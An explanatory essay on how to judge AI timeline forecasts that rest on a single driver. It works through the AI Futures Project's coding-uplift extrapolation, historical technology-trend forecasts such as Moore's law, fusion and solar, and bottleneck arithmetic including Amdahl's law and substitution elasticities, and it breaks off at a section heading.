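# Judging AI timeline forecasts that rest on a single mechanism

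## What a forecast from one mechanism claims

A timeline forecast for artificial intelligence is a dated prediction, or a probability distribution over dates, for when AI will reach a stated level of ability, called the forecast's target. Some forecasters put a date on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that does almost all cognitive work better than people do. Others choose a narrower target, such as an AI that can take over the programming at an AI company. If the forecaster doesn't define the target, nobody can grade the forecast afterwards. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes this criticism of the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" but gives no definition of what would count as AGI.

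A single date also hides how unsure the forecaster is. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the dates by which each of them put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. Daniel Kokotajlo's dates were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Eli Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. They work on the same model and read the same evidence, but their 50% dates are about two years apart and their 90% dates about forty. The forecasts also change quickly. Kokotajlo's 50% date had been late 2029 at the turn of the year and mid-2028 in April, according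 to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Many timeline forecasts start from the observation that AI improves when a particular input, the driver, grows. They then extrapolate from how fast the driver is growing. A single-mechanism forecast has only one driver, so it would no longer support its predicted date if that driver stopped growing or stopped raising AI's abilities.

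### Three candidate drivers

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. The model predicts missing pieces of text, and the training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make better predictions more likely. More computation makes it possible to use more parameters and more text, which lowers prediction error. Researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to this decline.

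Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat what led to success. When a program can check the answers, as it can for many mathematics and coding problems, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Correct solutions can also help train the next model, which can then attempt harder problems.

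In self-play, a system improves by competing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaZero. It played itself millions of times and became superhuman at the board game Go in about a day, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd's introduction to AI timelines for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026).

### The four premises

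Getting from "this driver is growing" to "AI will reach the target in year X" takes four premises.

1. The driver keeps growing until the forecast date.
2. Its growth keeps raising the capability measure (the score or quantity that tracks ability) at the rate fitted to past data.
3. The measure carries over to the target, so that a system with the required score really has the ability in question.
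4. Nothing else that the target needs will lag behind.

Let D(t) be the amount of the driver at time t, f the fitted relation between driver and measure, and M* the score that stands for the target. The forecast date is the time T at which f(D(T)) = M*. An error about the driver's growth makes D wrong, an error about the rate makes f wrong, and an error about what the score means makes M* wrong. The equation has no term for the premise that nothing else will lag, so that premise is easy to forget.

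A forecaster who is fairly confident of each premise should be much less confident that all of them hold. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it do, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. That is the chance that the argument works as stated. The chance of reaching the target on time could be higher, because another mechanism might produce the same result.

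In one argument from 2025, one premise held but the next did not. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at reasons for expecting very fast progress that year: AI companies would greatly scale up reinforcement learning, get very large training runs to work, and perhaps reach a time horizon of eight hours by August. (A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. The evaluation organisation METR runs the best-known test.) The companies did scale up reinforcement learning. The time horizon also grew faster than before, doubling about every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024, but it did not make the large jump that the argument required.

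The link from measure to target can be weak even when the measure is predictable. A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive has to decide how long a horizon such a system would have, such as a month or a year. Lifland and colleagues concede that the right value is unclear, and that perhaps no finite value would be enough.

### Forecasts with several drivers

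Todd's case for taking AGI by 2030 seriously has four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer about each question, and scaffolding. Longer thinking uses computation when the model runs instead of when it trains. Scaffolding is the surrounding software that gives a model memory and tools so that it can work through a task in many steps. A growing stock of computation underlies all four. 80,000 Hours estimates that training computation has historically grown about fourfold a year and that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, which together give a twelvefold yearly gain in "effective" computation.

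Todd expects all four drivers to keep working until at least 2028, and expects at least one new driver by 2030, since one has appeared every year or two. Recent history gives this some support. In 2024 many observers thought that progress from pretraining was running out, just as reinforcement learning on reasoning problems began to produce gains. A slowdown in pretraining would have undermined a forecast based on pretraining alone, but would only have somewhat slowed the progress Todd forecasts.

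The four drivers all depend on the same chips and the same pool of researchers, though, so having four protects a forecast well against one method running out but rather poorly against a shortage of chips. Todd thinks growth in the supply of chips and researchers will probably slow around 2030. One company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it may be able to support only about 20% more chip production each year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power for training would then grow by roughly 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently.

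It also does not by itself show that the target needs only what the drivers supply. The strongest objection Todd finds is that AI will master well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, ill-defined ones, where there is no quick check to train on. Suppose coding is half of a software engineer's work and AI makes it ten times faster. The engineer still needs 55% of the original time, so output less than doubles. Todd replies that AI is also improving at messier tasks, from a lower starting point. The resulting forecast is loose. Todd puts about 40% on AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that still arrives before 2036, and 30% on everything else, and adds that these can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

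In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) grades the first version of this forecast, from March 2025. Todd reports that all four drivers kept working, as predicted, but that the numbers attached to them were mostly too low. In a separate forecast in August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd, unsure whether the faster trend would last, had often picked numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd underestimated how much AI would improve with each step of growth in the drivers.

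### Surveys of experts

Survey respondents give a date or a probability, and each reaches it by their own reasoning. The best current example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. We can't tell from the 60% figure which belief the experts should now revise, because it combines many people's views about many causes.

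The panel does collect reasons. Murphy and colleagues went through 1.7 million words of them to find the mechanisms behind fast and slow forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that a later round asked directly what would enable or block AGI. According to Lee, that round gave a median of 2050 for AGI, under a demanding definition that requires AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the cost of a human. But a median of dates does not rest on any one respondent's reasons, so a critic can dispute the definition or the choice of experts but has no mechanism to test.

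### Extrapolating an outcome: the uplift model

Another approach extrapolates a result and leaves its causes implicit, as Todd does with revenue. The leading AI companies together earn about $100 billion a year, and that total has more than tripled annually. Four more years of such growth would bring it to around $10 trillion, which Todd takes as a sign of something close to AGI.

The August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project contains a simpler example that can be worked by hand. It measures capability by coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no speed-up, so the gain from AI is uplift minus 1. In the model, this gain doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median estimates for the three inputs were an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and a threshold of 20x for the Automated Coder.

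From 2x, uplift reaches 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty. The general formula is

months to target = doubling time × log₂[(threshold − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)].

With these inputs that is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which from mid-August 2026 lands in May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Threshold | Months to target | Date |
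|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.3x | 5 months | 20x | 30 | February 2029 |
| 1.3x | 3.5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

None of these variations is far-fetched. For the starting uplift, a METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR believes this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April 2026, put their own speed-up at 4x on average. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement that falls between these figures. Outside data do not narrow the range much. Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It estimated that on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work that would have taken an engineer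 without AI more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

The doubling time is less certain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain over 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or one doubling every two months. The 4x figure came from users of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was ahead of trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly. The two surveys are also not quite alike, since the 1.25x is a median among 30 especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x is a geometric mean.

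In the table, a start of 1.3x with the faster doubling gives the same month, May 2028, as a start of 2x with the slower doubling. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the date while disagreeing about both the current level and the trend.

All five rows, however, leave most of the argument unchanged. The constant doubling time assumes both that the causes of uplift will keep growing and that their growth will keep raising uplift at the same rate. The formula includes none of these causes, so a coming shortage of chips or data cannot change the forecast until it has already shown up in the uplift figures. The forecast also requires the gain to double a little more than four times from 2x, or six times from 1.3x, while the surveys behind the trend cover fewer than four doublings.

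Raising the threshold to 32x, the median value in the group's fuller model, delays the predicted date by less than four months. This calculation tests how much the choice of number matters, but not whether a company whose programmers work 20 or 32 times faster would rather lose the programmers than the AI.

The formula leaves out the possibility that something else will lag, so the authors adjust their final forecasts by hand to account for it. Lifland suspects that modeling training data properly would make the forecast date slightly later, at least where AI-generated data cannot fully replace real data. Brendan Halstead wonders whether the limit will be "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether the AI reasons soundly and does what its developers want. The uplift trend already reflects past problems of that kind. But if technical skill is of little use without good epistemics and alignment,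 and these improve more slowly than skill does, uplift would grow more slowly than the trend predicts. The fuller model includes some of the causes missing from the formula, such as growth in computation and the effect of AI on AI research, but it still assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

Kokotajlo draws some confidence from getting similar dates by extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue. This agreement is decent evidence against a badly chosen threshold in any one of the extrapolations. It is much weaker evidence that the trends will continue, because all three depend on the same investment in chips and research, and a shortage that slowed one would probably slow the others.

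A steady trend can also speed up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of the fuller August model had given less than a 4% chance to the estimate the group was using by November 2026 for how much AI was speeding up AI progress.

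## How forecasts from technology trends have fared

People were extrapolating trends in other technologies long before there was any AI progress, and many of the dates they named have now passed. We can therefore check whether the trends continued and, separately, whether they brought what the forecasters expected. For example, a forecaster can be right about the price of computing in 2019 but wrong about nearly everything people would do with it.

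### Did the trends continue?

Most of the evidence is about costs, which are easier to compare across technologies than speed or quality. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from the manufacture of aeroplanes, that cost falls as a power of the total number produced so far. If y is the cost of one unit and x is cumulative production, Wright's law is

y = B · x^(−w).

Every doubling of cumulative production then lowers the cost by the same percentage. Economists call this an experience curve. Moore's law began as a forecast about the number of components on a computer chip, but researchers who compare technologies use a general version, in which cost falls exponentially with time t:

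y = B · e^(−mt).

Under Wright's law, costs fall because people make more of a product and learn from making it, whereas under Moore's law they fall over time, regardless of how much people make.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a law based on annual production (economies of scale), and two laws that combined causes. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the data up to some past date, forecasting later costs and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's slightly behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Putting more causes into a formula did not automatically improve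 its forecasts. The law that combined Wright's and Moore's fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Wright's law and Moore's law performed almost equally well because production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies. When cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = w · g. For example, solar panel production was doubling about every three years while prices fell by about 10% a year, which can also be described as a 26% fall per doubling of production. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

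This limits what the good record shows about single-mechanism forecasts. If production growth suddenly slowed, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall more slowly, while Moore's law would predict no change in their rate of decline. Nagy and colleagues could not determine which was right, because their database has too few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth. The hindcasts therefore show that costs tend to keep falling at the old rate while the likely driver keeps growing, but they offer very little evidence about what happens after it slows.

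### How the error grows

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong a trend line is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for 53 technologies by treating cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the logarithm of the cost moves by a fixed amount μ, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock.

Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage of raw material raises the price this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price. Fitting a straight line through the data instead assumes that prices will return to the line.

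Two things then make a forecast miss. New shocks pile up over the forecast period, and the forecaster has estimated the trend from a limited number of past years and so has it slightly wrong. If the forecaster has m years of past changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of one year's squared noise, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from accumulating shocks and the τ²/m term from misjudging the trend. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate the noise as well. With five years of data, the typical error is about 1.5 times one year's noise for a forecast one year ahead, 4.5 times at five years and 14 times at twenty. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that the misjudged trend is the larger source. By this standard, surveys seven months apart are weak grounds for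 extrapolating AI's coding uplift 21 months ahead.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against more than 6,000 hindcasts that reached up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than they would if each year were independent. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and set it at 0.63 to match the observed errors. They found no significant bias at horizons up to eleven years. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had enough data to test this.

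Their worked example forecasts the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over 33 years of price changes, the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with yearly noise of 0.15 (one standard deviation). The central forecast for 2023 is therefore 0.82 × e^(−1), or about $0.30. With the allowance for runs of good and bad years, the variance of the ten-year forecast error is about 23.5 times that of one year's noise, so its standard deviation is 0.15 × √23.5, or 0.73. Two standard deviations either way means multiplying or dividing the central forecast by 4.3, which gives a 95% interval of $0.07 to $1.29.

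That interval is very wide for a technology with three decades of steady progress, and its top end is above the starting price. At 0.10 a year, an error of 0.73 equals about seven years of progress, so the year in which modules would reach $0.30 was uncertain by roughly seven years in either direction. Farmer and Lafond found that yearly noise rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, so dates are not much easier to predict for faster-improving technologies. Transistors and DNA sequencing, for example, improved far faster than solar modules, but their progress also varied more from year to year.

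Even these intervals may make trend extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no clear fall in cost. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Nobody had that record when the first reactors opened, and for decades experts forecast American nuclear costs at about a third of what they turned out to be. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, but required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excluded technologies that never reached the market. The hindcasts therefore describe technologies already known to be improving, which did better as a group than the technologies people once made hopeful forecasts about.

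### Did they bring what forecasters expected?

The best-known test of wider predictions uses *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of eight technical experts graded the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each judge scored each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

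About 45% of the forecasts passed. The pass rate was about 80% in computers and communication and no more than 50% in any other field. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright suggests that Moore's law may have made computing more predictable than other fields. This is a natural explanation, since cheaper chips helped almost every item in the computing group, whereas no measured trend was leading towards hibernation. But the grading can't establish it, because there was no rival set of forecasts from 1967 to compare with. The computing items may simply have been easier. One of them, "pervasive business use of computers", is also hard for a judge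 to reject. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, and they agreed least about the vaguely worded ones.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to fault. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant only that each item had a good chance, but thinks the rest of the book supports the literal reading. If so, they expected about twice as many successes as they got.

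Older forecasts did no better. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and expertise in the subject did not improve accuracy.

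Patrick Dixon's 1998 book *Futurewise* predicted that homes would have many phone lines by 2005 because lines were getting cheaper. Dixon was roughly right about the price trend, but people with mobile phones and broadband had no use for so many lines.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil relies more heavily on exponential trends than almost any other forecaster. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he began studying rates of change after concluding that technology businesses often fail because their timing is wrong, even when they build what they intended. Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy of 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two.

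Other graders get much lower scores. A strict reader who counts only predictions that came true as written gets about 7% from the list that Kurzweil's business partner, Peter Diamandis, cited in support of the 86%. Separately, 34 volunteers graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. The technology news site Slashdot reported that they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on the rest. The predictions for 2019 did considerably worse than Kurzweil's predictions for 2009.

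The gap between 86% and 7% arises mostly because graders differ on whether a near miss counts and whether a product that exists but few people use counts as "widespread". The 2019 exercise is the most informative of the three because many people graded a fixed list for a fixed year. It also shows where the method failed. One prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through people's glasses, and every volunteer who graded it marked it false. Computing had become much cheaper by then, but such calls also required comfortable displays and people who wanted to make calls that way.

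In other cases Kurzweil had the trend itself wrong. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would grow by more than a year every year. In the United States it was growing by about 0.2 years annually, and much of the faster growth elsewhere came from poorer countries catching up.

Success rates like these combine forecasts that failed for different reasons. Four well-documented trends show more clearly which premise held and which failed.

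### Moore's forecast for 1975

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made the original forecast in the trade magazine Electronics (1965), predicting that the number of components per chip "for minimum cost" would reach 65,000 by 1975. The forecast rested on five data points, from a single transistor in 1959 to a circuit of 50 to 60 components in 1965. Over that period the number of components had roughly doubled every year, and Moore extended the trend by ten years.

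Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, plotted the chips that had appeared since, and they lay close to the line. The most complex was a 16,384-bit memory made of charge-coupled devices (CCDs). Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, put it at about 32,000 components, half the number forecast. On an exponential trend, this is a small miss, because it means nine doublings in ten years instead of ten.

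The success depends on which chips one counts, though. Moore plotted only chips near the limit of what manufacturers could make, and his graph has none between 1965 and 1968. Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, quotes Moore's later explanation that hardly any product from those years came close to the limit. Chips from those years would have fallen below the line. The choice also matters at the end of the period. Intel's 8080 microprocessor of 1974 had only a few thousand transistors, and a line drawn to it would show the count doubling roughly every year and a half. Moore was forecasting chips near the limit and was nearly right about them, but someone who read the forecast as a statement about chips in general would have been off by a factor of ten.

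Moore's 1975 revision is more instructive than the original forecast because it separated the trend into its causes. Annual doubling since 1959 implied about 65,000-fold growth in components per chip. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. That left a factor of about 100 for what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", mainly ways of wasting less space. Moore saw nothing to stop chips from growing or lines from shrinking for some years, but the active parts of a CCD memory were already packed side by side, with almost no wasted space. Moore expected at most another factor of four from cleverness, and predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

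The doubling time lengthened at once. Moore had delayed the change in his forecast because Intel was developing bigger CCD memories, which would have kept the industry on the old trend for a while. Then engineers discovered that stray particles from packaging materials could erase bits stored in memory chips, especially CCDs, and the new memories never went on sale. Looking back in 1995, Moore concluded that his calculation had been better than his forecast. Without the contribution from cleverness, the calculation gave growth by a factor of 640 in sixteen years, or a doubling about every 21 months. The actual trend after 1975 followed that slope closely, so Moore's inside knowledge of forthcoming products had made his forecast worse.

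In 1975, a forecaster who had only the graph would have had no reason to expect a slowdown. The doubling had held for sixteen years, and under the formula for a random walk, a change of slope would have counted as chance. Moore could predict the slowdown because one of the three causes of the trend had a limit that engineers could already identify.

The later record of Moore's law is also not quite the record of a trend that people merely watched. Mollick argues that the law survived partly because Moore and others kept revising it, and partly because chip companies came to plan their production around it. Staying on schedule became steadily more expensive. Moore recalled that a piece of manufacturing equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968 and expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years of 1995. To show that spending could not keep rising like this, Moore extrapolated the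 chip industry's sales as a share of world output: 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025, and the whole economy by the middle of the century. In 2024 the share was a little over half a percent. (AI revenue that tripled every year, as in Todd's extrapolation, would overtake the world economy within about three years of reaching $10 trillion.)

### Clock speeds

For thirty years, making transistors smaller also made them faster. Moore described this in 1995 as an exception to Murphy's law: "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously." Until about 2004, forecasters could predict processor speed by extrapolating the trend in transistor size. Since then, the number of transistors on a processor has grown more than a hundredfold, but the highest clock speed of desktop processors (the number of steps they take each second) has less than doubled.

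The reason is heat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge switching takes), V the voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size, capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. If they also lower the voltage to 0.7, each transistor uses about half the power. Twice as many fit into the same area, so the chip gets no hotter. But below a certain voltage transistors leak current even when switched off, and by the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower it much. With the voltage fixed, each transistor uses as much power as before, so packing in twice as many doubles the heat per square millimetre.

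The driver kept growing but stopped raising the measure, so the forecast was right about D in the earlier equation and wrong about f. Engineers who knew the physics expected trouble before it showed up in the speeds, much as Moore had in 1975, but they could not have predicted it from the curve alone.

How much the stall in clock speeds mattered depended on what was being forecast. Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. This helps work that splits into many parallel parts, such as training neural networks, far more than it helps programs whose steps must run in order. A forecaster who had made AI progress depend on clock speeds would have wrongly predicted a slowdown.

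### Fusion

Physicists who want to generate power by fusing hydrogen nuclei track the triple product, which is the density of the hot fuel times its temperature times how long it holds its heat. The product has to pass a known threshold before the fuel can keep itself hot. From the late 1960s to the 1990s, the record in tokamaks, which hold the fuel in a ring-shaped magnetic field, rose several thousandfold and came within a factor of ten of the threshold. It grew about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. At that rate, it would have crossed the threshold in the early 2000s.

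Instead, the tokamak record barely moved for two decades. Much of the earlier progress had come from larger machines with stronger magnets, and the next machine was so expensive that it took an international consortium to pay for it. That machine, ITER in France, is still under construction, and in 2024 its managers postponed the start of research operations to 2034. The growth in size and magnet strength that had driven progress stopped because each step cost much more than the last, not because of any law of physics. Moore foresaw the same problem for chip plants.

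Even if the trend had continued, it would have been a poor guide to when fusion would power homes. The triple product doesn't measure whether a power station's walls can survive years of neutron bombardment, whether it can produce its own tritium fuel, or whether anyone will pay the price of its electricity. In 2022 an American laboratory used lasers instead of magnets to get more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers put in. This was a success by a different mechanism, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released.

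### Solar power

Solar modules are the favorite example of defenders of trend extrapolation, and Farmer and Lafond's price forecast for them has held up well. By the end of 2023, modules were selling for well under the central forecast of $0.30 per watt, but comfortably within the forecast interval. The learning that had lowered costs for decades continued to lower them, and production did not run out of any input.

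Experts were much too cautious about how far solar power would spread. Farmer and Lafond compared the trend with an International Energy Agency scenario that was meant to be favourable to renewable energy, in which solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar panels supplied about 1% in 2015 and about 7% in 2024, so they will probably pass 16% long before 2050.

The extrapolation of solar output also missed, but in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at its historical rate, it could supply 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. It will not come close, because electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use and solar supplies a small part of that. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, that the rest of a solar installation was not getting cheaper as fast as the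 panels, and that storage would matter more as solar power spread. The price forecast depended on manufacturers continuing to get better at making panels. The output forecast also depended on being able to use or store the electricity produced at midday and replace it after dark.

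## What a bottleneck is and when it delays progress

A bottleneck is something the target requires that the driver does not supply and that grows too slowly to be ready by the forecast date. Electricity storage is a possible bottleneck for solar power.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects the driver to reach the required level in 2028. The target also needs four times today's supply of a second ingredient, and that supply doubles every two years. There will be enough of it in 2030, so the target arrives two years late. If the target needed only twice today's supply, there would be enough in 2028, and the second ingredient would cause no delay even though it grows more slowly than the driver. The target arrives when the last required ingredient does, so delays overlap, and two shortages that both last until 2030 delay the target by two years in total, not four.

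People also say "bottleneck" when they mean diminishing returns or a hard ceiling. With diminishing returns, each further step takes more research as easy discoveries run out, but more research still produces progress, so the forecaster only needs to fit a flatter curve. At a hard ceiling, no additional input would help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% efficiency and so can become at most twice as efficient.

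A present weakness, meaning something AI does badly today, is not on its own evidence about when AI will reach a forecast milestone. In 2023, AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a person seconds. The best ones now complete tasks that take experts hours to days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A critic who said in 2023 that AI couldn't do hours-long tasks would have been right, but wrong to expect that weakness to last.

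### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how far a slow part holds back a job when everything else gets faster. If a share P of the work becomes N times as fast and the rest stays the same, then, in the form given in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026),

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − P) + P/N].

If 90 hours of a 100-hour job are done ten times as fast, the job takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours, which makes the whole job about five times as fast. If those 90 hours are done a hundred times as fast, the job takes 10.9 hours. Even if they shrink to nothing, the other 10 hours remain, so the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast. The same law applies to Todd's software engineer, whose output less than doubled when coding became ten times faster.

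The limit is hard to see early on. In the 100-hour job, the first doubling of speed on the fast part makes the whole job 1.82 times as fast. The next four doublings multiply overall speed by 1.69, 1.53, 1.36 and 1.22. After the first two doublings, the trend would look steady to someone with slightly noisy data.

In the uplift forecast, Kokotajlo put the Automated Coder at a coding uplift of 20x. If 5% of programmers' original work cannot be sped up, uplift can never exceed 20x. At today's estimated 2x, that 5% would take up only a tenth of their working time, so nobody would have much reason to notice it.

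### Newman's objection to AI 2027

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the software engineer Steve Newman applied this arithmetic to the scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. The underlying forecast is that research will progress at 5 times its human-only speed once AI outperforms the best human coders, 25 times once it outperforms the best researchers, and 250 times once it far surpasses them. Newman objected that speedups this large require AI to enormously accelerate nearly every activity in AI research, because the activities that speed up less soon take up most of the time.

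Under Amdahl's law, work can speed up 5 times overall only if at most 20% of it stays at its old speed. The limit is 4% for a speed-up of 25 and 0.4% for 250. A speed-up of 250 would fit a working year of 250 days into one day, so a single day's work that can't be sped up would take all the available time. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can currently take three months or more.

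The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't refute the scenario, which already includes the slow parts. In it, each copy of the coding AI does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, yet research as a whole speeds up only fivefold. The scenario also assumes that the slow parts later shrink to almost nothing. That assumption was a bet, because nobody had measured how much of AI research can be sped up.

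A little evidence now comes from Anthropic, which reports, according to Chan and colleagues, that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and didn't help with anything else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. That is far below 250 times, but the share grew a great deal in five months.

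### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law applies to jobs in which every part has to be done in a fixed amount. Often people can use more of one thing to make up for a shortage of another. Economists describe this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. If research output R comes from computing power for experiments, K, and researchers' labour, L, and both have equal weight, then

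R = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input caps output. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes R = √(K × L).) Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows from 1, for example because AI supplies extra researchers:

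| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Whether a fixed stock of chips would stop a large number of AI researchers from making progress depends heavily on σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyzed 27 yearly observations of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make computing power and researchers easy substitutes.

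They then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. Such experiments took more computing power as the models grew, and the estimate of σ fell to about zero. The first estimate implies that AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips with more thought, while the second implies that they would soon have no chips to test their ideas on.

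The data are too poor to choose between the two. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu set research computing at a third of training computing for every company and year, so the number of large experiments is constant by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That split is far from Whitfill and Wu's, though the two sources may not divide computing in the same way.

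### Weak links in the economy

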